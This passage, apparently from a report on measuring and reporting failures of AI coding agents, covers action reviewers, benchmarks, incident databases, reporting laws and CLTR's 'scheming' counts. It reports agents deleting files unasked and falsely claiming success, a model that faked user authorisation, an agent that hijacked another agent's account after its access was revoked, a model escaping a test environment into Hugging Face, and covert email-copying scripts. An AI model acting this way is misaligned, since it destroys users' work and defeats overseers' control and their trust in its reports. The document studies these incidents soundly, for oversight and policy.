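| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
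|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents most unnecessary blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. On a thousand harmless actions, it would reduce wrong blocks from about 85 to 4. Anthropic's choice is understandable, because users who are constantly interrupted may switch the checks off, but someone working on a production database might prefer the stricter first stage.

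Anthropic collected the 52 real actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. Engineers can use these incidents as a test and repeat it whenever they change the reviewer. The test is small, and it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used it to tune the first stage and to choose what the reviewer sees, so the reviewer may do worse on new cases. A separate set of incidents that the engineers tuning the system never see would give a better estimate of its performance.

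Wrongly blocking an action usually does little harm, because the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and prompts the user for a decision, or ends the process if the agent is running without a user interface.

### When users report worse answers

In August 2025 Anthropic received complaints that Claude had become worse, which are harder to interpret than reports of a definite event such as a deleted folder. Its postmortem of 17 September traced the decline to three bugs in the systems that ran the models. The first, which began on 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to that model. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic greatly increased that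 share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

Users had started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after they became more frequent and persistent. By then two more bugs had appeared, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The bugs overlapped and had different symptoms, so users' descriptions conflicted. Once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so one person could have repeated trouble while a colleague had none.

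Anthropic's internal tests didn't show the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules protected users by limiting engineers' access to conversations not submitted as feedback, but this also made it harder to find examples of the fault.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately giving them worse answers to save computing power. Anthropic denied this and blamed the bugs, so the users had noticed a real change even if they were wrong about the reason. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the first bug began. Developers can find such bugs faster by recording which server and configuration produced each answer, and then checking whether complaints cluster after a particular change.

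### Turning a report into a test

Once developers understand a failure, they can build a regression test and run it on later versions to check whether the failure has returned. They can test whether an agent would fail in the way a report describes even if the report is unproven. For example, the AI Incident Database has an unverified account from September 2026 in which a user let Claude Code repair isolated copies of some software. A helper agent allegedly followed Windows directory junctions, which are folders that redirect to another location, into the live project and deleted about 48,000 files.

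The developer would set up a folder of copies with a junction leading to a second folder, then ask the agent to repair the copies without warning it about the junction. After each run, a script would check whether any file in the second folder had changed, because the agent's own summary is unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* mentions an agent that claimed "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The developer would need many runs to detect a rare failure, and a matching task in which the user does want the linked files deleted, because an agent that refused every deletion would otherwise pass.

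Benchmarks cover more kinds of failure but may be further from what users reported. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, from October 2026, starts from 1,823 programming exercises based on 115 real repositories. Its introduction mentions news of an agent deleting a company's database, but none of its nine task types re-creates such a case. In one deletion task, the researchers move a source file into an unrelated software package and ask the agent to remove the file that doesn't belong. They then compare the remaining files with the originals.

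Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, deleted files without being asked in 12% of the file management tasks and in none of the other tasks. Some of these deletions probably happened because the agent had to delete a file and chose the wrong one. This mistake differs from Kudish's case, in which the agent started a cleanup after finishing the task.

Scripts can check for deleted files, but the benchmark uses a language model to judge some other failures. The researchers compared the model's judgements with the majority view of three people on 200 samples. The model agreed with the majority 96.5% of the time on whether the agent had read the right files, but only 72% of the time on whether it had met the task's requirements. Developers should therefore compare the actual files wherever they can.

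The benchmark also gives some evidence of which fixes work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding written rules to the prompt barely changed the average rate of misbehaviour, which rose from 12.8% to 13.0% in the agent smolagents and fell from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. CODE-KIT, which combines guidelines with specialised tools chosen for each task, reduced the rates to 6.1% and 12.3%. Developers may therefore reduce misbehaviour more by giving an agent a tool that can edit only one function than by telling it to leave the rest of the file alone.

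That average weights eleven measures equally, including syntax errors and deleted files. In smolagents, about 43% of the improvement came from the agent reading the right files more often. Unrequested deletions fell only from 3.3% to 2.5%, which accounts for about 1% of the improvement. A developer responding to a report of lost files should check that measure separately, because the average could improve greatly while agents delete almost as many files as before.

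### Training on user ratings

Developers can also train a model directly on user feedback, but users' approval is an unreliable guide to good behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal, a score that the model is trained to increase, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and believed that the update's changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

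OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the version anyway. The ratings and the trial shared a weakness, because a user can enjoy a flattering answer that a more careful reader would reject.

Ratings could cause a different problem in coding agents. A user may click thumbs up after reading that all the tests pass, then discover days later that the agent never ran them. A developer who trains on that rating rewards the false claim.

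Users' responses to permission prompts would be no safer as training data. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to reject a clearly dangerous command, so a model trained to produce commands that users approve could learn that dangerous ones are acceptable. Developers can still use low ratings and refused commands to find sessions to investigate, then decide what to train on after someone has checked what the agent did.

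## Public databases and legal reporting duties

Developers choose what to publish about the reports they receive. Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, keep records independently of developers, and laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers to report the most serious incidents to the authorities. For example, a freelance programmer might ask an agent to tidy a project and lose a folder of uncommitted work that takes a week, or about $3,000 of paid time, to rewrite. This incident would fit the definitions of both collections but fall below the reporting thresholds of all three laws.

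### The AI Incident Database

Users can submit a case through a form on the database's website. The form needs the web address, title, author, date and full text of a source, according to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). If the freelancer has only a private support ticket, they would have to put their account online first, and it would still be a weak basis for a new record. The guide ranks official documents first, then independent reporting, then specialised or local sources. It ranks first-hand social media posts last, for cases where a post is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it.

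Editors at the AI Incident Database first enter the source, keeping its wording. They then attach it to an existing incident or create a new one with a number, a date, a cautious title and a neutral description of about 500 characters. The database calls every source document a "report", so a news article counts as one even if the user never complained to the developer. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four per incident.

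To qualify, a case must be a specific event with an identifiable AI system, adequate evidence, and harm or near harm that probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the system. The freelancer's case qualifies if editors accept the evidence. The November 2025 Cursor case is harder to classify because the user never named a lost file. It could count as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the loss. A user's habit of committing code might count as independent protection, though Atherton and McGregor don't discuss that example.

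The editors don't investigate whether each claim is true. In issue #40710, a user blamed Claude Code for resetting a repository, then found that another program was responsible. If someone had submitted the issue to the database on its first day, it would have been a detailed source that seemed to meet every condition. The editors would later have had to reclassify or remove the record.

The AI Incident Database groups sources about the same event under one incident. It has four sources for Matt Shumer's deleted home directory and four for Bruno Lemos's database. Both users blamed GPT-5.6 Sol, but these are separate incidents. Editors can link a second event to an earlier one as a "variant" if the system is the same and the causes and harm are similar, but the causes here were different. A third case, from 28 July 2026, has three sources. A Claude Opus 5 agent gave a database tool the address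 of a live database instead of the disposable one the tool expected, and the tool dropped all 22 tables. The September case in which an agent allegedly deleted about 48,000 files has only one source. The number of sources depends on how much people wrote about a case, so it's a poor guide to how much the user lost.

The database's labels can also mislead. It lists Shumer and Lemos as both deployers and harmed parties, because "deployer" includes anyone who operated the system. A researcher who assumed that all deployers were companies that had put agents into service would mistakenly count some victims among those companies.

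One incident can also affect many people. Claude Code stored passwords and access keys contained in commands that users had approved for reuse, and some users then published their settings files. Researchers reportedly found 31,088 distinct secrets in public GitHub repositories, of which 5,343 still worked. The database lists this as a single incident, number 1846, so it counts the same as an incident in which one person's folder was deleted.

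Submissions that describe a danger but no specific harmful event become "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog in the review queue of submissions that didn't qualify as incidents. The complaint from the Codex user hani3, whose agent had stopped asking before it edited files, would probably be an issue because the user mentioned no loss.

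### The OECD's monitor

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor collects cases from the news automatically. A service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards groups that seem unrelated to AI incidents, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents (actual harm) or hazards (plausible future harm). The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Another model uses three of the articles to write the event's title and summary and rate its severity. It also checks whether the event matches an existing entry.

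The freelancer's forum post can't enter the OECD's monitor unless a news outlet writes about it. The OECD has been developing a form for direct submissions, but its *AI Incidents* still describes the monitor as tracking cases reported in the press, which it says are probably a small subset of all incidents.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and according to the OECD, it is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. OpenAI's statement about deleted files came six days after Shumer's complaint, so coverage of the statement could have produced a second entry. The OECD also gives inconsistent figures for the monitor's output, with around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

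The OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, based on March 2026 news reports about a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The study covered nearly 700 cases in which AI systems ignored instructions, evaded safeguards or deceived people, but the monitor filed the news reports as one "AI incident". A count of entries would therefore include the study once and miss the individual cases in it, although some of them may also have their own entries.

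The label is also unreliable. All 15 articles in the entry were about the same study, but the model labelled 14 as describing an incident and one as describing a hazard. Its reason for the hazard label was that nobody had reported direct harm. The majority rule also gives extra weight to republished text, since two of the Greek articles have identical headlines. The model's explanation for the whole entry counts risks to critical infrastructure as actual harm, but under the OECD's definitions a risk alone is a hazard.

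Atherton and McGregor have a better rule for such studies. They file a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying individual events, and create an incident only for an event that someone could document separately.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out what a direct submission should contain. It keeps 29 of 88 possible fields from four existing systems. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the systems, and the other 19 filled gaps. Governments can adopt the framework for voluntary or compulsory reporting, and can make more of the fields mandatory.

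| Group | Number of fields | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | Description, submitter, supporting material, system version |
| Harm details | 4 | Type of harm, severity, amount lost |
| People and planet | 3 | Who was affected, effects on human rights |
| Economic context | 4 | Industry, link to critical infrastructure |
| Data and input | 1 | Link to the training data |
| AI model | 3 | Link to the model, or to several systems interacting |
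| Task and output | 2 | The system's task and level of autonomy |
| Other information | 3 | Action taken, steps to reproduce |

Only seven fields are mandatory: the title, the description, the system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. The freelancer could fill in all of them. They would choose "I am a user of the related AI system", call the agent a direct cause, and select economic or property harm. Of the five severity levels (hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster), "incident" would fit.

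An investigator would learn less from this form than from a good bug report. The system's name and version and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional, and there is no field for the exact prompt. Another optional field records whether the system needs a human's approval or acts alone, which gives a rough idea of the permission mode. Perset and colleagues wanted to help policymakers compare incidents across countries and industries, so fields such as industry are useful for that purpose even if they don't help an engineer find a fault.

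### What developers have to report by law

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties, one for high-risk systems and one for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

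| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | Originally 2 August 2026 |
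| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour duty an authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
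| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the EU article's start date, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before those dates, even if its own start date hasn't formally changed.

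The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines for incidents involving models with systemic risk: 2 days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Act doesn't specify a number of days for these models.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), three of them are death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic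 risk.

Law firms differ on which developers the duty covers. Davis Wright Tremaine says it applies to large frontier developers, while Mayer Brown (2025) says it applies to all frontier developers. The wording of the law supports Mayer Brown's reading. The section reproduced by Counsel Stack provides a channel for incident reports from "a frontier developer or a member of the public", and limits only a separate channel for risk assessments to large developers.

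A user's report can start the reporting period under these laws, because it may be how the developer discovers an incident. In California, the developer has 15 days from discovery to report it. Developers that have signed the EU code also agree to look for serious incidents in sources such as social media and incident databases, and to tell users how to report them. But the developer must notify the authorities only if the event meets the legal definition.

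### The deleted folder under each law

The freelancer's case falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category, regardless of the harm, because the category doesn't include ordinary coding agents. The Act reserves it for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and for safety components of certain products.

The duty for general-purpose models comes closer to applying, since a leading coding agent may well run on a model with systemic risk. It then depends on whether the lost folder counts as serious harm to property. The Act sets no minimum sum, but a week of one person's work is unlikely to be enough. If one fault destroyed the files of thousands of users, a regulator might add the losses together.

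California law's "loss of control" category requires death or bodily injury, so it excludes this case even though the user might reasonably say they had lost control of the agent. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. At $3,000 each, more than 333,000 users would have to lose a folder in the same incident. The damage must also come from particular conduct, such as a cyberattack or, in the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user". An agent that ignored an order to stop might fit that description, but the damage would be far below the threshold.

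In issue #8549, the agent told its user it had reverted an edit that was still there. That false statement wouldn't bring the case under SB 53 either, because the law covers deception of the developer.

New York's threshold for property damage is also $1 billion. The bill the legislature passed in 2025, before later amendments, covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". That describes many complaints about overeager agents, but the behaviour also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which deleting a folder would rarely do.

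### Reporting directly to the authorities

Members of the public, like developers, can confidentially report critical safety incidents to California through a portal linked from the Office of Emergency Services page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The freelancer could complete everything except the reasons. The law requires the office to review developers' reports but lets it choose whether to review those from the public.

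This channel doesn't create a public record of individual cases. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't state on its page how many reports it has received. AI CERTs, a training company, writes that the office may release aggregated data starting in 2027 and that reports are exempt from public records requests.

In the EU, anyone who believes that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. This doesn't suit a user whose agent made a destructive mistake if the company hasn't broken the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found only two independent organisations that actively collected reports of AI incidents from the public.

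### Proposals to lower California's threshold

Even a serious intrusion may fall outside the current definitions. In August 2026, after one of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise confidential information. The attack isn't publicly known to have caused any deaths or billion-dollar losses, so the parts of the law that depend on harm probably didn't cover it.

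On 18 September, California's governor ordered state agencies to recommend further safety measures by 16 November. Anthropic and OpenAI responded in October. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) reports that both companies support wider incident reporting that includes cases where a model bypasses safeguards or exceeds its authority.

The second of these is close to the definition of permission abuse. Without a minimum level of harm, it could cover the freelancer's deleted folder if the request to tidy the project didn't authorise the deletion. Developers would then have to decide whether the user had authorised the agent's action for a large share of the complaints on their trackers. A narrower rule could require a report only when an agent gets past a technical control or affects someone other than the user. This would exclude most deleted folders but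 include an agent that used a colleague's credentials.

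## What the number of reports can and cannot show

If California widened its rules in either way, developers would file more reports even if their agents behaved as before. Similarly, the number of user reports can rise because assistants fail more often, or because more people use them, notice their failures or decide to post about them.

### Four factors behind a count

A simple model separates these explanations. The expected number of public reports in a month is:

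E(R) = S × f × n × r

S is the number of sessions, the denominator needed to turn a count of failures into a rate. The assistant fails in a session with probability f, the user notices a failure with probability n, and a user who has noticed one reports it publicly with probability r. In this model, each session has at most one failure, and each failure has at most one report.

The figures in this example are invented.

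| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Chance of failure | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the user notices | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the user then reports it | 2% | 4% |
| Expected public reports | 10 | 40 |

Reports quadruple even though the assistant fails just as often per session, because there are twice as many sessions and users are twice as likely to report a failure. They may be more likely to report one after reading about someone else's deleted project. If the developer had also halved the failure rate, there would still have been 20 reports in July, double the earlier number, and the product would have looked worse despite the improvement.

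Sessions also vary in length. An agent that runs 100 commands in a session has roughly ten times as many chances to delete the wrong file as one that runs ten. If users start giving agents longer jobs, the failure rate per session can rise even if the rate per command stays the same.

| Term | What a developer can do | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Count them, if they pass through its servers | Guess from published user numbers |
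| Chance of failure | Check a random sample of transcripts | Run tests, or study whatever real sessions are available |
| Chance of noticing | See whether users objected during the session | Survey users |
| Chance of reporting | Compare those objections with reports sent from the app | Survey users |

Even a developer needs a lot of data to estimate a low failure rate. At the rate in the example, a random sample of 10,000 transcripts would contain about ten failures, and a developer who found ten could only say that the true rate was probably between 0.05% and 0.18%. How often users notice failures is harder to measure, because a user who discovers the damage the next day leaves no sign of it in the transcript. When people run models on their own computers, there may be nobody who can count the sessions.

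### Counting reports on X

*Scheming in the wild* tracks one such count over five months. Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs wrote the study for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a research organisation in London. They searched X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat, so the count excluded posts that described a failure only in words.

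The search found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, told to keep anything doubtful, discarded 94.6% of them and left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. The researchers told it to choose the lower score when uncertain, to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, and to give zero to any post without a transcript. Posts from experiments did not count. 895 posts scored at least 5, and after the researchers merged posts about the same event, 698 incidents remained.

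The paper's abstract calls the 183,420 posts that passed the first screening "transcripts", though some may have contained only a picture and a complaint.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum to qualify. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. A score of 5 means that scheming-related behaviour is a better explanation than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the account open to doubt. With a threshold of 6, the study would have reported 182 incidents.

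The researchers tested nine models on 52 posts that two people had also scored. The two people agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. A consensus of two people is less erratic than either person alone, and therefore easier to match, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model judges posts better than a person does.

A test on 52 posts also can't detect a small error rate, which matters because so few posts qualify. If the model wrongly gave a passing score to one unsuitable post in a thousand, about 180 of the 895 would be mistakes. At a constant rate, these mistakes would have grown only as fast as the number of posts, so they would not explain the rise the study reports. But the error rate may have risen as people posted more screenshots of agents at work, which may be easier to misread than screenshots of chats.

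### What the 4.9-fold rise controls for

The researchers compared the first month of the study with the last. They used two other counts from X to check whether people were simply talking more about AI.

| Count | 12 October to 12 November | 9 February to 12 March | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
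| Posts about AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

The 4.9-fold rise is the product of a 1.7-fold rise in posts about possible scheming and a 2.9-fold rise in the share of those posts that qualified as incidents. If people had just posted more of the same mixture of jokes, complaints and evidence, incidents would also have risen about 1.7-fold. General publicity is therefore a poor explanation for the whole increase. The rise is also far too large to be a chance fluctuation, although a significance test can't show what caused it.

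The comparison doesn't control for the growth in agent use. Someone who moves from a chatbot to a coding agent may post about AI as often as before, but the assistant can now delete their files, so serious incidents would rise while the number of posts hardly changed. Several new coding models and the agent framework OpenClaw came out during the study. In a blog post, Tech Jacks Solutions argues that the five-fold increase closely tracks companies' adoption of agents, so the underlying rate may have been fairly stable. That is plausible, but establishing it would take monthly figures for agent sessions.

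Users may also have become better at reporting. The study counts only complaints with a transcript, and after a few widely shared cases, more people would know that a screenshot makes a complaint credible. In the model, this raises r without changing f.

*Scheming in the wild* lists more capable models, wider adoption, changes in reporting and changes in the models' tendencies as possible causes of the rise in reports, and does not choose between them. The researchers are less careful when they write that scheming-related incidents "are increasing sharply", because they counted reported incidents, and wider adoption or changes in reporting could raise that count without a higher failure rate.

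The CLTR now runs the count continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. Eastern Eye gives no figure for the growth in use over those two months. Also in July, Matt Shumer lost his home directory and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so users may have been more alert to failures and willing to post about them. According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), the observatory warns that its statistics depend on how widespread AI tools are and how willing users are to speak openly. The OECD's AI-generated entry on the same figures, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), does not mention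 this warning in its headline.

Totals also depend heavily on who collects the reports. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May through July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The observatory recorded about twice as many in July alone. The database covers many more kinds of harm, but it includes only incidents with a source that its editors accept, while the observatory requires only a convincing post.

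### The dispute over "scheming"

Satyen K. Bordoloi, a journalist and scriptwriter, objects to the CLTR's wording and its method. He argues that "scheming" implies planning and a hidden agenda, whereas an agent that deletes files may have misunderstood the request, lost track of the context or had ambiguous permissions.

The study counts behaviour as "scheming-related" if it is either covert or misaligned, so an agent that openly ignored an order would count. The researchers acknowledge that they often can't tell whether a model is pursuing a different goal or is bad at following instructions, and that the most severe harms they found may have resulted from failures of capability. Some of their cases also rely on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it produced its actions.

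Bordoloi goes too far when he attributes all 698 incidents to failures of capability, permission and the like. In one, after an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, the agent reportedly took over another agent's account to keep posting. Misunderstanding explains this less convincingly than it explains a wrongly deleted file, whether or not the agent had anything like an intention.

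The only incident to score 8 shows how much the reading of a report can depend on missing context. An agent published a blog post shaming Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python library matplotlib, after he rejected its code. Bordoloi suggests that the agent's owner may have ordered or permitted this. The owner later shared the agent's standing instructions, which the researchers say were not explicitly designed to trigger such behaviour. That makes a deliberate set-up less likely, but it doesn't rule out an instruction in another message.

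Bordoloi's statistical argument is weaker. He rounds the number of posts to 180,000, calculates that 698 is about 0.39% of that, and concludes that AI systems show no scheming 99.61% of the time. But the other posts include jokes, ordinary errors and complaints with too little evidence, so they don't represent sessions in which an assistant behaved well. Millions of uneventful sessions never led to a post. The 0.39% measures how selective the scoring was, not how often assistants fail. The actual failure rate could be higher, because users may fail to notice or report many incidents.

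A random sample of conversations would be better evidence of frequency than the number of reports, but the suggested 100 users would be too few to measure rare failures reliably. If each had two sessions a day for five months, the sample would contain about 30,000 sessions. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would appear about three times on average, with a 5% chance of not appearing at all.

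AI Central's *Profitable Panic* makes a similar complaint about news coverage, which it compares to the coverage of plane crashes. Nobody writes about the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so readers get a distorted picture of the risk. But without the total number of sessions, we can't tell how large the distortion is, or whether failures are rare or common.

### Who is missing from the reports

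The CLTR's researchers think their count misses many incidents. Some users may be reluctant to post, professional developers may be unable to share transcripts of confidential work, and people with less technical knowledge may not realise that the assistant did something unusual. The study covers only X, whose users include many technology professionals, so it probably includes more failures by coding agents than by chatbots in schools or hospitals.

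Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that the GitHub issues they studied over-represent severe failures. Nobody can calculate a product's failure rate from these issues. A popular agent will also have more issues than an obscure one with the same faults. When a user leaves out the model version, nobody can use the report to compare releases.

Comparing tasks also requires knowing how often users do each one. Bug fixing and setup or configuration account for more than 65% of the 547 incidents. If they also make up about the same share of agent sessions, their incident rate is no higher than that of other tasks. These tasks may be riskier because agents change files and settings while doing them, but the share of incidents alone can't prove it.

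### Silent failures

Failures that users never notice are missing from every collection of user reports. In one case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a user asked for the source of an answer about lake sizes, which the model had found by running Python. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the model uploaded a file to cite as the source and did not tell the user. The user would have seen an answer with a citation and had no reason to complain.

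Some incidents occur with no user there to notice them. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police never saw it. Anthropic made the incident public in October, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. This near miss caused no damage that could have alerted anyone.

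Failures that users don't notice distort the mix of reports as well as the total. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file as often as it falsely claims to have run the tests, and users notice 90% of the deletions but only 10% of the false claims. If users are equally likely to report either failure once they notice it, there will be nine reports of deletions for every report of a false claim. A developer who set priorities by counting reports would badly underestimate how often the agent makes false claims.

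Users discover some false claims only by accident. In one incident from X, Claude Opus 4.6 told a user that it had saved some work to disk, and confirmed this when the user asked twice. The work existed only in the model's context, the text it was handling, and disappeared when the software condensed that text. If the session had ended with a finished copy on screen, the user might have noticed the loss much later and blamed something else. A fall in reports could therefore mean that assistants fail less often or that their failures are harder to notice.

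### Duplicates, fakes and reports by the assistant

Duplicate reports inflate the count. Of the 895 posts that passed the CLTR's scoring, 112, or one in eight, were about the same episode, in which OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails. If duplicates had not been merged, that episode would have been counted as 112 incidents.

The researchers first grouped posts with similar wording. They then merged groups that mentioned the same product and kind of action within 60 days and had at least loosely similar wording. This wrongly joined six cases in which Claude had deleted different users' data, so they reviewed all groups of three or more posts and separated those six. But the review also wrongly split five posts about the company Replit into five incidents. By the paper's description, two posts concerned one deleted database, two concerned one erased codebase, and the fifth was a round-up of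 several agents' failures. The paper describes this review as manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it. A few such errors would barely change a total of 698 and don't explain a 4.9-fold rise.

On issue trackers, maintainers often label a second report of the same fault "duplicate". Al Hasan and Biswas removed issues with that label before coding the rest. This is sensible for listing kinds of failure, but if two users had each lost a folder to the same bug, the count would have included only one of the losses.

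People can also invent or exaggerate incidents. Screenshots are easy to edit, and dramatic ones attract attention. The CLTR's researchers consider links to shared chats more reliable because the user can't alter the linked conversation, but most coding agents run in a terminal or an editor and produce no such link. The scoring model was told to penalise jokes, advertising and implausible evidence, but it had only the post as evidence, and the researchers suggest contacting the person who posted it when more certainty is needed.

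Reports that the assistant drafts are harder to classify, because the user is honest and the incident may be real. A user whose agent has just deleted something can ask the same agent to write the complaint, as may have happened with the November 2025 Cursor post. This saves effort, so r rises and more failures become public. The draft may also contain confident guesses about the cause, which make it look better supported than a short complaint in the user's own words. If many users' drafts share the same headings and phrases, software that looks for duplicates may merge unrelated incidents. The CLTR requires a transcript and gives a polished summary without one a score of zero, which offers some protection. It isn't clear how common such drafts are on issue trackers and forums.

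### What reports can show without a denominator

One well-documented report is enough to prove that a failure can happen outside a laboratory. In an incident from the CLTR's collection, Claude wrote itself a message that appeared to authorise a deployment, deployed the site, deleted files in the process, and then claimed the user had sent the message. Even without knowing how often this happens, a developer can decide that software should mark which messages come from the user.

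Reports also reveal problems that researchers had not thought to look for, such as unauthorised deletions, which were missing from the papers Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed. The CLTR found cases on X in which Gemini treated conversations with real users as tests and adjusted its answers. Researchers had mostly worried that models would detect real tests and behave better during them.

Real incidents have consequences that a test can only imitate. Google's Antigravity agent erased a user's entire D: drive, including years of photographs and client work, in response to a request to "clear the cache". Claude Code ran `terraform destroy` on a live system that held two and a half years of students' submissions. An agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent tokens worth about $270,000 to someone who had asked for a small sum, and the token's price then fell by 60%. A benchmark could have recorded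 each action as a failed task, but it could not have measured the photographs' value to their owner or the reaction of other investors.

Outsiders can collect all of this without a company's permission, so they do not have to rely on what developers choose to disclose. They can also collect it quickly. A post may appear within minutes of the event, although database editors may take weeks to add it.

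### Compared with tests and logs

Tests before release show how many times a task was attempted, which user reports do not. A tester who runs a task 1,000 times and sees 20 deletions can estimate the failure rate for that task. The tester can also repeat the test with another model under the same conditions, which isn't possible with user reports. But testers can only measure failures on tasks they think to test, and the resulting rate doesn't directly apply to users with different projects and habits.

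Tests can also be wrong in ways that are hard to spot from the score. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a test in which OpenAI's o1 appeared to scheme because the detector scored an empty file in the set-up as a covert violation. The model had only read files up to that point. The same post reports that models acted about the same whether they believed they were in a test or in real use. If that holds more widely, it weakens the common objection that models behave differently when they think they are being tested, though the post questions how far to trust this result because the detectors were so unreliable.

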